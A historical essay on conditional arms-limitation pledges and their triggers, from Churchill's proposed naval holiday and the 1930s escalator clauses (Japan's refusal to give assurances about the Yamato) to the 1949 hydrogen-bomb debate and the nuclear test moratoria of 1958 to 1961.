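Britain would build two extra ships for every German ship beyond the 12. If Germany dropped one or even two years' ships, Britain would promptly cancel its own for the same years, unless some other country did something dangerous.

Churchill used 1913 as his example, expecting Germany to build three ships that year and Britain five. If both took a "holiday" from building, Germany would save between £6 million and £7 million, and Britain would not build its five battleships. Churchill said that was more than he expected the Germans to hope to eliminate in a brilliant naval action.

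Britain's offer required no treaty and little trust. Britain did not normally begin its ships until Germany had started its own, so Germany could have left its 1913 ships unbuilt and watched what Britain did. If Britain had broken its word, Germany would almost certainly have noticed five new battleships in British yards, and it would have lost some months on three ships.

Churchill said that Germany would neither gain by building more nor lose by building less. By his own reasoning, a holiday would have helped Germany slightly. Earlier in the speech he had argued that people compare navies by percentages in peacetime, but that the difference in numbers matters in war, because the two sides sink each other's ships and the larger fleet has some left over. If Germany laid down 14 ships and Britain 25, the gap between them would grow by 11. With the holiday, the totals would be 11 and 20, and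 the gap would grow by only 9.

### Why Germany refused

Germany enlarged its navy law anyway. In July 1912 Churchill added four dreadnoughts to Britain's programme for the next five years, according to a cable in Papers Past. He had announced in March that Britain would respond this way to two extra German ships.

Germany rejected the proposed holiday, as it had other such offers, according to Mental Floss' *World War I Centennial Gathering Fleets*. Kaiser Wilhelm II sent word that such arrangements were possible only between allies. When Churchill repeated the proposal in 1913, German officials objected that a year's pause would leave shipyards idle and skilled men out of work.

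Disbelief was probably not the main reason. Britain would have saved the cost of five ships to Germany's three, and its Liberal government had a strong reason to want the savings because it had social reforms to pay for. Britain had also just carried out the unpleasant half of its promise. The only real gap in the promise was the exception for dangerous developments elsewhere, since Germany could not control what other navies built.

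The terms were a much bigger obstacle. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, had planned his fleet around the belief that a navy two-thirds the size of its opponent, or 10 ships to Britain's 15, had an even chance of winning. Churchill's standard allowed Germany 10 ships to Britain's 16, and his programme of new ships was harsher still, at 14 to 25. Britain was promising to keep Germany just short of the strength that would have made the effort worthwhile, however many ships Germany built.

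At that ratio, Germany's leaders seem to have preferred racing to mutual restraint, as players do in the game Deadlock, at least while they could afford to race. A more believable promise would only have made Germany more certain that it would have the smaller fleet.

The ratio held for a while without an agreement. According to The Spectator, Churchill said in March 1913 that the two governments held practically the same view of the proportions of their fleets for the next three or four years, which he called "an independent coincidence of opinion". British matching may have helped by showing Germany that more ships would gain it nothing. But Germany was also starting to spend much more on its army and might have slowed its shipbuilding whatever Britain did.

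### The escalator clauses

After the First World War, the naval powers wrote their ratios into treaties. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and guns with a 16-inch bore, and allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage allowed to either Britain or the United States. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain, the United States and Japan accepted these limits, but France and Italy did not, so the three needed protection in case a country outside the agreement began to build.

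Article 21 of the 1930 London Naval Treaty was an example of what came to be called an escalator clause. As printed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, it let a party exceed its tonnage limits if new construction by a country not bound by those limits "materially affected" its security "in the opinion of that Party". The party had to tell the others how much it would add and why, and they could then add tonnage in proportion. The State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* shows that in 1936 Britain, the United States and Japan all kept tonnage under this article and a provision for transfers between types of ship.

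Japan wanted naval equality with Britain and the United States. After failing to get it, Japan walked out of the negotiations for the next treaty in January 1936, and Britain, the United States and France signed without it in March. Their treaty, which appears in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, mostly limited the size and guns of each ship and no longer limited the size of whole fleets. It had separate triggers for raising the gun and tonnage limits because the signatories had Japan in mind.

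| | What it limited | Trigger | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930, Article 21 | Total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines | Building by an outsider that, in a party's own opinion, materially affects its security | That party adds what it says it needs, and the others add in proportion |
| 1936, Article 4 | Battleship guns, to 14 inches | Any party to the 1922 treaty fails to agree by 1 April 1937 | The limit becomes 16 inches |
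| 1936, Article 25 | Battleship size, to 35,000 tons, and other limits on ships and guns | An outsider authorises, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | Notice, consultation, and freedom to depart from the limits after three months |

The gun limit rose automatically but the tonnage limit did not, as the naval history site Navy General Board points out. People often confuse the two. Under Article 25, a country had to state exactly how it intended to depart from the limits and why, then try to agree with the others on keeping the departures small.

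The signatories had almost eliminated the detection lag among themselves. Each had to send the others a ship's tonnage, dimensions, speed and guns at least four months before laying its keel. Japan, whose navy they most wanted to know about, had no such duty.

### The gun limit goes, 1937

The Western powers were suspicious of Japan's building plans before the treaty came into force. In December 1936 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, reported that foreign naval attachés there thought Japan might build battleships of up to 50,000 tons with guns of 16 inches or more (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, 1936). Such ships might make existing ones obsolete and so let Japan match the Western powers in quality if not in numbers. Britain had information that Japan was testing 18-inch guns. Japan's navy minister had told party politicians that the navy intended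 to keep its shipbuilding secret.

Britain decided to appeal to Japan directly. In January 1937 Cordell Hull, the US Secretary of State, summarised the planned message in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Britain would tell Japan that Japan was the only naval power opposing the 14-inch limit, and would ask it to do nothing that would force the others to invoke the escalator clause and bring down the whole treaty system. Japan first answered that it opposed limits on the quality of ships without limits on their number, as Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*.

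Japan formally declined on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937). The deadline passed five days later, and the limit rose to 16 inches. The trigger was the lack of an agreement by a fixed date, so there was nothing to estimate or argue about.

The two main signatories used their new freedom differently. Papers Past's *Mounting Big Guns* reports that in July the United States announced, with "the greatest reluctance", 16-inch guns for its next two battleships. Britain kept 14-inch guns for the ships it was already planning. Papers Past's *Naval Gun Limitation* (1937) attributes this to confidence in a new quick-firing gun, which Britain meant to keep whatever Japan decided.

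### The tonnage limit goes, 1938

The 35,000-ton limit was harder to escape because Article 25 required that a larger ship had been built or at least authorised. By early 1938 the signatories had only rumours of such ships. An MP asked about Japanese battleships of 43,000 tons, and Time reported 46,000. Anthony Eden, the British Foreign Secretary, spoke of "persistent and cumulative reports" (Hansard, 1938).

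On 5 February Britain, France and the United States each sent Japan a note saying they would resume their liberty of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. Japan replied a week later that it could not provide the information or the assurances, and it turned down talks on tonnage and guns, Eden told MPs (Hansard, 1938). According to Papers Past's *Naval Building*, Japan thought it unfair to be treated as the violator of a treaty it had never signed, denied wanting a navy that would menace anyone, and offered to discuss limits on numbers first.

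One late chance to avoid escalation came when Japan's ambassador in London, acting on his own initiative, asked the Foreign Office what assurances would be enough. The American diplomat Herschel Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the British wanted Japan to state that it had built no ships over the limits, was building none and did not at present intend to. They also wanted to know its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and to have fair warning of any change. In exchange, Japan could have similar information about their ships, and nobody would have to publish the figures. A navy with nothing to hide would have lost little by accepting these terms. The approach failed, as the British had expected.

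The signatories still had no proof that Japan was building such ships, and France admitted that it had been unable to establish this with certainty. On 8 March, Hull wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach and that using Article 25 was therefore "open to serious objection". But he thought Japan's refusal to give information affected American security.

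Hull would have preferred to rely on Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances and so fit a refusal to answer much better than Article 25 did. But Article 26 only let a country change its building programme for the year and gave it no right to exceed 35,000 tons, so the powers used Article 25 and adjusted their reasoning. Later in March, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull proposed telling the world that Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports. This treated a lack of evidence as grounds for action, though the treaty did not list silence as a trigger.

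At the turn of the month, Britain and the United States gave formal notice that they would exceed the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. Papers Past's *Naval Force* reports that France would not follow unless another European power did. Japan posed little threat to France, but larger German or Italian battleships would, and France worried that its neighbours would build up to any new limit once the old one was lifted.

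The three then argued over whether to set an upper limit, and how high. The United States at first refused one. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting on 12 April at which the British pressed for a limit, arguing that even a high one was better than none. Washington gave way, and *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* records Hull's statement that 45,000 tons was the lowest figure it could accept.

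That became the new limit on 30 June, with guns still at 16 inches. Britain thought it too high and told the other naval powers that for the present it would build nothing over 40,000 tons (Hansard, 1938). Germany signed a similar protocol the same day, and Italy joined the main one in December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938). In July, a Foreign Office minister was asked whether Britain would try Japan again. He answered that Japan had been unwilling to give any assurance before or during the talks and that he saw no point (Hansard, 1938).

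### What Japan was building

The rumours were true but understated what Japan was building. Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato in November 1937, three months before the Western notes, and it laid down her sister ship Musashi the week Britain and the United States invoked the clause.

| | Tonnage | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Attachés in Tokyo, December 1936 | Up to 50,000 | 16-inch or larger |
| Question in Parliament, February 1938 | 43,000 | |
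| Press report, February 1938 | 46,000 | |
| New treaty limit, June 1938 | 45,000 | 16-inch |
| Yamato | About 64,000 | 18.1-inch |

Yamato was over 80% heavier than the old limit allowed and more than 40% heavier than the new one allowed. The earliest estimates, from 1936, were the most accurate. The attachés came closest on tonnage, and British intelligence learned of the 18-inch gun, but the powers left the gun limit at 16 inches. Japan kept the real figures so secret that American intelligence still believed for much of the war that the ship had 16-inch guns.

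### A wrong estimate and a refusal to answer

Germany could have done little to prevent the false alarm of 1909. It accurately said it was keeping to its schedule, but the Admiralty did not believe it. Opening its shipyards might have settled the matter, but would have shown a likely enemy exactly how its ships were built. Japan, by contrast, could have held off the escalation of 1938 with a private letter. When the trigger is a rival's refusal to answer, the rival largely decides whether it is met, and a rival that is staying within the limits can easily avoid it by answering.

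A rival may still refuse for other reasons, such as pride, a habit of secrecy or a wish to hide weakness. Suppose the signatories thought there was a 50% chance that Japan was building oversized ships, that it would certainly refuse to answer if it was, and that there was a 40% chance it would refuse if it was not. A refusal would then raise the probability that it was building them from 50% to about 71%. That is far from proof, but it may justify preparing larger ships. The three-month delay in Article 25 made acting on a refusal more reasonable, because it gave Japan time to change its mind before anyone was free to exceed the limit.

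Silence also provides no figure to match. McKenna's forecast was wrong, but it gave Britain a number of ships to build against, and within three years anyone could compare it with the German fleet. Japan's refusal suggested only that its ship was probably over 35,000 tons. The new ceiling came from bargaining over the lowest figure the United States would accept, and it was 19,000 tons below the ship's actual size. A refusal can therefore trigger a threshold rule, which requires only a yes or a no, but it is no use for a matching rule, which requires an amount.

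The more serious weakness is that a rival can lie when it answers. Germany had agreed to the same limits in a separate 1937 treaty with Britain, and it reported its new battleship Bismarck as a 35,000-ton ship when the true figure was more than 41,000 tons. Japan's rivals dropped their 35,000-ton limit after Japan gave no answer, but Germany's false figure prompted no such change.

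## The proposal to hold back the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

Germany could misreport the Bismarck's tonnage because foreigners had no way to check it. A nuclear explosion in the open air is much harder to hide, since its radioactive dust drifts across borders. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and within days an American aircraft picked up the fallout over the Pacific. American scientists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, and it took four. The physicist Herbert York recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that most of Washington was astonished anyway.

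Some officials wanted to answer with a far bigger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, and its designers can make the explosion as large as they like by adding cheap fuel. Nobody yet knew how to build one. In October the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to try. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired this committee of scientists and engineers.

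### The committee's two answers

Eight of the General Advisory Committee's nine members met at the end of October 1949, and none would endorse a high-priority programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. They reported that they disagreed about whether the promise not to build it should have conditions (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted the United States to forgo the bomb unconditionally. Their annex to the report declared that a superbomb "should never be produced". They thought it uncertain that the Soviets would have one within ten years, and did not think an American programme would deter them from trying. If the Soviets ever used one, they argued, the United States could retaliate with its large stock of atomic bombs about as effectively as with a superbomb.

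The six also hoped to set an example. Over lunch during the meeting, Oppenheimer told the physicist Luis Alvarez that the Soviets would build the bomb if, and only if, the United States did, according to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989). He was assuming that Stalin would match whatever the United States did, and he had little evidence for it. McGeorge Bundy, who had been President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for the hope.

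Even their promise may have had an unwritten condition. According to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security clearance hearing that the committee had told the Commission this could not be "an unqualified and permanent opposition".

The other two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, had leaned towards building the bomb the day before. In their annex, they called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They asked the president to say publicly that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought it "highly probable" that the United States could detect another country's advanced programme leading to a test, even without inspectors.

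This was a threshold rule with two triggers. The United States would be free to go ahead at once if the Soviets refused the pledge, and would otherwise hold back until somebody tested a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi did not say what would happen after a test, only that American atomic bombs were adequate for "military" retaliation (their quotation marks) against the production or use of a Super. A review of Bundy's later book in The New York Review of Books interprets them as meaning that the United States should build the bomb if the agreement failed.

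Galison and Bernstein point out a tension between the annexes. All eight members held that atomic bombs were a good enough answer to a Soviet Super, so it is unclear why the United States would need its own Super once the Soviets had one. The plan makes most sense if atomic bombs could make up for the lack of a Super for a few years but not permanently.

Lee DuBridge, one of the six, gave some support for the first half of that in December. A bomb's area of destruction grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a Super with 1,000 times the energy would destroy only 100 times the area. He thought that about thirty atomic bombs would do the same job on any realistic target.

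### Why a test made a good trigger

The committee saw "no experimental approach short of actual test" that would show whether a design worked, so a government could not be sure it had the weapon until it had exploded one. Other governments would notice the explosion, and they could detect a Soviet test without sending anyone onto Soviet territory, which Stalin would never have allowed.

A test is an event, so it is less likely than an estimate to cause a false alarm. An American president could not have inferred a thermonuclear explosion from the size of Soviet factories, the way the Admiralty had inferred German dreadnoughts from the size of German ones. The committee also expected that a country might need many tests before it had a workable bomb, which suggested that the first test would come well before an arsenal.

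The work leading up to the test was much harder to detect. Both the Soviets and the Americans could have signed the pledge and continued with theory, engineering and the production of tritium, the rare form of hydrogen that the early designs needed. The committee recommended reactors that could make tritium, though its majority did not want them built for the Super.

It was also hard to separate allowed tests from forbidden ones. The committee strongly favoured work on boosters, which are atomic bombs that burn a little fusion fuel to raise their efficiency, and the United States planned to test one in 1951. A pledge against every thermonuclear test would have ruled that test out, while one against only superbombs would have led to arguments about how large a fusion explosion had to be before it counted.

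The United States would also have needed time to catch up after a surprise Soviet test. The committee thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. That estimate was for a start in 1949, but it was the best available guide to how long catching up would take. The time might have been shorter, since a Soviet test would prove that a hydrogen bomb could be built and theoretical work would have continued in the meantime. Even so, Fermi and Rabi were asking the country to rely on its atomic bombs for perhaps several years.

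### The case for building the bomb

Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed hardest for the Super since 1942, thought that waiting for a Soviet test would be fatal. If the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb before the United States had one, he wrote to colleagues at Los Alamos on 13 October, "our situation will be hopeless". He also believed that Soviet scientists were progressing at least as fast as American ones. If he was right, a policy of holding back until the rival's first test would allow a response only when it was already too late.

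The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, told the defence secretary in November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They thought it would be a useful deterrent and cheap for the damage it could do. In January they added that an American decision to abstain would not stop anyone else.

Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, had proposed the crash programme at the start of October. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, he wrote that the country must be as completely armed as any possible enemy, and that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up a weapon on moral grounds. He also noted that scientists had foreseen the atomic bomb's "superlatively destructive power" in 1941, and that some of the committee's own members had recommended thermonuclear research in 1945.

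Strauss also put his argument to a fellow commissioner, Henry Smyth, as three written questions: could the Soviets build a Super, might they try, and if so, could the United States risk not having one? Smyth wrote "yes" to the first two and "I don't know" to the third.

These arguments worked better against the majority's unconditional promise than against Fermi and Rabi's pledge. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee and wanted the bomb built, scorned disarmament by example, but he accepted that the United States might offer to give up the Super in exchange for "a just and enforceable system of control". The physicist Karl Compton came closer to answering Fermi and Rabi when he told Truman that abstaining without inspection was foolish because nobody could trust the Soviets. But their plan did not rely on Soviet good faith, because it assumed that the Soviets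 could not hide a test. Detecting tests was a weaker safeguard than inspection, and whether it was enough depended on how quickly the United States could respond.

Bundy found no record that anyone ever asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate.

### Truman's decision

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners told Truman that they could not settle the question among themselves. He referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman.

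Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and came away baffled. An aide remembered him asking how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, the three men recommended that Truman go ahead. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. He announced the decision the same day, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

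Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but the pledge depended on what they had already done. Britain had also substituted a rival's capability for its actions in 1909. Under that test, conditional restraint can never start, because a capable rival always meets the condition for ending it.

Truman had forbidden officials and scientific advisers to discuss the hydrogen bomb publicly, and he was offered little choice beyond renouncing it unilaterally or building it. Bundy, who regretted the outcome, thought Truman chose correctly between the two.

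### The attempt to postpone the first test

The American programme was in trouble until early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out how to use the radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. The government scheduled a full-scale test for November 1952.

That spring Acheson convened a panel on disarmament. Its consultants included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). Bundy was the panel's secretary, so his later essay is partly about a cause he had supported. Galison and Bernstein report that Acheson had not expected the panel to take up the coming test, but its members tried to prevent it and to get all thermonuclear testing banned. The members argued that nobody could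 develop the bomb without tests, and that an agreement might still be possible before the first one.

Bush pressed the case with Acheson in person. He explained at Oppenheimer's hearing in 1954 that a test ban was the only kind of agreement he had thought possible with the Soviets at the time, because any breach would be known at once. Acheson would not try to stop a programme that had so much technical success and political support, and nobody took the idea to Truman.

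The plan was much safer for the United States than the one Fermi and Rabi had offered. American scientists now had a promising design and a device nearly ready to fire, so they might have answered a Soviet test with one of their own within months. But the device weighed about 80 tons and was not yet a weapon, and officials expected the first usable bombs to take another 18 months after a successful test.

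For the same reason, the offer might have looked worse from Moscow. Both countries would have stopped testing, but the Americans would already have had a design for the bomb, whereas in 1949 neither side had known how to build it.

### What waiting would have cost

The first Soviet test involving fusion came nine months after the American one. Strauss saw no reason to think the United States would have had time to catch up if it had waited for the Soviet test. York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, compared the tests and disagreed.

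The yields below are in megatons, each equal to a million tons of TNT. Those for the Soviet tests are later figures than York's.

| Date | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 | First superbomb, too bulky to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 0.5 | Very large atomic bomb |
| August 1953 | Joe 4 (USSR) | 0.4 | Partly thermonuclear, but not a superbomb |
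| March 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 | Superbomb readily adaptable for aircraft |
| November 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | 1.6 | Superbomb using a method like Teller and Ulam's |

The Soviet bomb of August 1953 used a large amount of fission fuel to burn a fairly small amount of fusion fuel, and it was no more powerful than King, which used no fusion. York reckoned that the Soviets did not have a true superbomb until three years after Mike.

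York then supposed that the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviets had ignored its example. The Americans would have detected the August 1953 test, seen at once that it was partly thermonuclear, and begun a crash programme. If that programme had moved at the pace of the real one, they would have had a superbomb by April 1956. York thought that better computers and continued work on theory and boosters might have brought the date forward to September 1955.

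In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets test theirs in November 1955, as they really did, and the Americans are between two months ahead and five months behind. In the case he thought most probable, the Soviets take until 1957 or 1958, because without the Mike test they don't learn that a much better design exists. York argued that a few months would have meant little, since a country needs years to go from a first test to a large arsenal. In the meantime, the United States would have had its atomic bombs, with King for the few targets that needed a bigger one.

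His argument refutes the claim that waiting would certainly have been a disaster, but it depends on the Americans having the right idea on schedule. Teller and Ulam had it during the calculations for a 1951 test called George. That test was part of the response to the first Soviet bomb and might not have taken place if the United States had held back. If the Americans had instead needed five years from August 1953, they would have been almost three years behind the Soviets.

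York's more optimistic case is also doubtful. He suggested that Soviet scientists may have learned something from Mike's fallout. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping to learn from the fallout in it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. The Soviets still learned from Mike that a very large thermonuclear explosion was possible, but they would have learned more from a chemical analysis.

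Bundy found York convincing on the technology but not on the politics. He thought a president who had held back alone and then faced an apparent Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage, even if physicists said the United States could catch up.

### Would Stalin have held back?

Bundy criticized the United States for never asking the Soviet Union to agree to a ban on thermonuclear tests large enough to be detected from abroad. Such a ban would have required no inspectors and put no limit on theoretical work. The United States had to propose it before the first test, because a ban could prevent the weapon from being developed only while nobody had one. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted, or that an agreement would have lasted.

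Sakharov's memoirs give good reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, already understood the hydrogen bomb's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have rushed to exploit it.

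Historians have since found evidence in Russian archives that fits this. The Soviet government ordered research on a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, more than a year before the American committee met. It gave the order to build one on 26 February 1950, within four weeks of Truman's announcement, so the American decision may have sped up work that was already under way.

Sakharov was a young physicist in 1949 and had no part in Stalin's decisions, but his account is strong evidence against Oppenheimer's hope of leading by example. It is weaker evidence against the Fermi and Rabi plan, which did not depend on Stalin's goodwill. If Stalin had refused the pledge, the United States would have lost a few months at most and could have made a better public case for going ahead. If he had signed and prepared in secret, the Americans would have found out when the Soviets tested a bomb.

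Delay might also have had some value in itself, because Stalin died in March 1953. York thought Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms limits than their predecessors, might have dealt with the superbomb if it had arrived late enough, though he put the chance at much less than even.

### How much time the trigger leaves

If Stalin had signed and cheated, the outcome would have depended on how long the Americans had between the trigger and the first Soviet superbomb. The gap during which only the Soviets had tested one would be

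detection lag + American development time − time from the trigger to the Soviet superbomb.

The detection lag for a test was under a month, so it matters much less here than the other two terms. The first row below shows York's worst case at the pace of the real American programme. The three months in the last row are a guess.

| Trigger | American development time | From trigger to Soviet superbomb | Gap |
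|---|---|---|---|
| August 1953 test | 32 months | 27 months | 5 months |
| August 1953 test | 60 months | 27 months | 33 months |
| November 1955 test | 32 months | None | 32 months |
| November 1955 test, with an American device ready | 3 months | None | 3 months |

York's result therefore depends heavily on the Soviet test of August 1953, which gave 27 months' warning. The Soviets could have skipped that test. The Americans skipped that kind of bomb on their way to Mike, and a Soviet government that had promised not to test would have had a strong reason to do the same. No one could count on the string of failures that the committee expected, either, since Mike and the Soviet superbomb of 1955 both worked the first time.

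If a government promises restraint until a rival demonstrates the weapon, it can protect itself by preparing everything short of its own demonstration, as the United States had nearly done by the autumn of 1952. But the rival can do the same, and then the promise prevents little except the tests. The government could instead end its restraint at an earlier sign, such as the rival's production of tritium for a superbomb. That might have given the United States years of warning if it had been able to find out what Soviet reactors were making.

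## Nuclear test pauses that end when another state tests

Fermi and Rabi's idea of holding back until another country tests was not adopted in 1949, but the nuclear powers returned to it in 1958 and have used it on and off since. By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had hydrogen bombs, so a pause could slow improvements to the weapons but no longer prevent their development. Public fear of fallout was a major cause of the first pause. The three countries conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), and in 1954 fallout from the Bravo test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

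### The first pause, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union stopped testing first, at the end of March 1958. It had just finished a series of tests, and it reserved the right to resume if the United States and Britain continued theirs, which they did.

President Eisenhower wanted to know whether anyone could police a test ban. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". Khrushchev, in *Replies of Mr. N.S. Khrushchev*, complained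 that the Western governments were not stopping at once, as he had. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out more tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

The Soviet Union tested again in the first days of November, almost immediately breaking the condition for the American pause. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower (1958) announced that this freed the United States from "any obligation", but that it would continue to hold back "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too. Eisenhower helped the pause last almost three years by overlooking a breach that, under a grim trigger, would have ended it in the first week.

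Both governments changed their terms in 1959:

| Date | Who paused | What would end the pause |
|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | Soviet Union | Further American or British tests |
| August 1958 | United States | A Soviet test, or the end of one year |
| August 1959 | Soviet Union | Tests by "the Western Powers" |
| December 1959 | United States | An American decision, announced in advance |

In August 1959, the Soviet Union said it would be "free of this pledge" not to test only if the Western powers resumed testing, according to *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Time pointed out that the Americans then had to either resume first and suffer a propaganda defeat or let the pause continue.

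Eisenhower did not want the United States tied indefinitely to a pause without inspections. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter reminded colleagues that the experts' confidence about underground tests rested largely on a single underground explosion. Newer American data suggested, wrongly, that the experts had been too optimistic. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said that the United States considered itself "free to resume" testing but would give notice first. The American pause no longer formally depended on Soviet actions, but in practice the Soviet pledge still restrained both countries, because an American test would have released the Soviet Union from it.

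Eisenhower added that weapons research and "laboratory-type experimentation" would continue. Los Alamos went on to conduct about three dozen secret experiments as part of this work, each releasing less energy from fission than a pound of high explosive would. Nobody abroad could have detected them, and the two governments had never agreed whether such experiments counted as tests.

They had not agreed about France either. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. It was plainly a Western power, but the Soviet pledge referred to powers that "resume" testing, and France had never tested before. The Soviet Union did not treat the first French tests as releasing it from the pledge. In May 1961 it warned that it would test if France continued testing, and France held no more tests before the Soviets began theirs.

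### A decision made in July

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. The American government had learned of the announcement through intelligence only shortly beforehand, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. The first test took place on 1 September. More than 40 followed in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, at roughly 50 megatons.

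Khrushchev had known about the decision to test for at least eight weeks. On 5 July 1961 he told China's deputy premier, Chen Yi, that the party leadership had made it and that the scientists would probably be ready in six weeks to two months. The *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961) shows that he meant to "cast the responsibility on the imperialists" and expected an outcry from pacifists and intellectuals. He wanted a warhead 1.5 times as powerful for the same weight. He also wanted to pressure the West over Germany, where he was threatening to sign a peace treaty that would upset West Berlin's status. CIA analysts correctly judged that September that Berlin had almost certainly played a major role in the decision (CIA, 1961).

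The trigger had little to do with how the pause ended, since neither the United States nor Britain had tested. When Khrushchev defended himself to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, a few days after the first explosion, he talked mainly about Western threats of war. He mentioned France's tests to complain that nobody was asking France to stop, according to the *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961). Nehru told him that the public had thought nuclear testing was finished, and that Khrushchev had done much to make them think so.

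President Kennedy said in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962) that the Soviets had secretly prepared to test for many months. That is very plausible, since no country could organise more than 40 nuclear tests from scratch between early July and September. There is no good evidence that the Soviets had also exploded bombs in secret. The official Russian list of Soviet tests, published in the 1990s, has none between November 1958 and September 1961. The Soviets broke their promise by testing, not by preparing, as Eisenhower had openly kept American weapons research going too.

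The Soviets still had a long head start in atmospheric testing, from which they were learning the most. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and held the first within two weeks, but he could not immediately test in the atmosphere, and at first did not want to. American atmospheric tests began in late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet ones. Kennedy feared the next Soviet series, which scientists could plan with two or three years' worth of new data to analyse, though he did not think this one had given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority.

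One remedy is to stay ready to test at short notice, which would also have shortened the dangerous gap in Fermi and Rabi's plan. Kennedy claimed his government had explored this thoroughly and found it impossible. He argued that, especially in a free society, top scientists would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stand by waiting for another country to break its word. If he was right, an open country and a closed one can agree to the same terms and still face very different risks, since only the closed one can order its scientists to wait.

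Kennedy concluded that the United States should "never" again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He repeated the point in January 1963, when he postponed some underground tests during talks, saying that the United States had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium" (Kennedy, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). Khrushchev wrote that American tests in the atmosphere would automatically force the Soviet Union to resume its own, according to *Soviet Threat To Resume Tests*, a Reuters report of March 1962. He was treating America's response to his tests as a new provocation. Together, the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

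### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

By the spring of 1963 the treaty talks had stalled over inspections. American negotiators had once wanted 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and Kennedy was now willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev would accept two or three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position", which suggests that he resisted inspections partly to hide that weakness.

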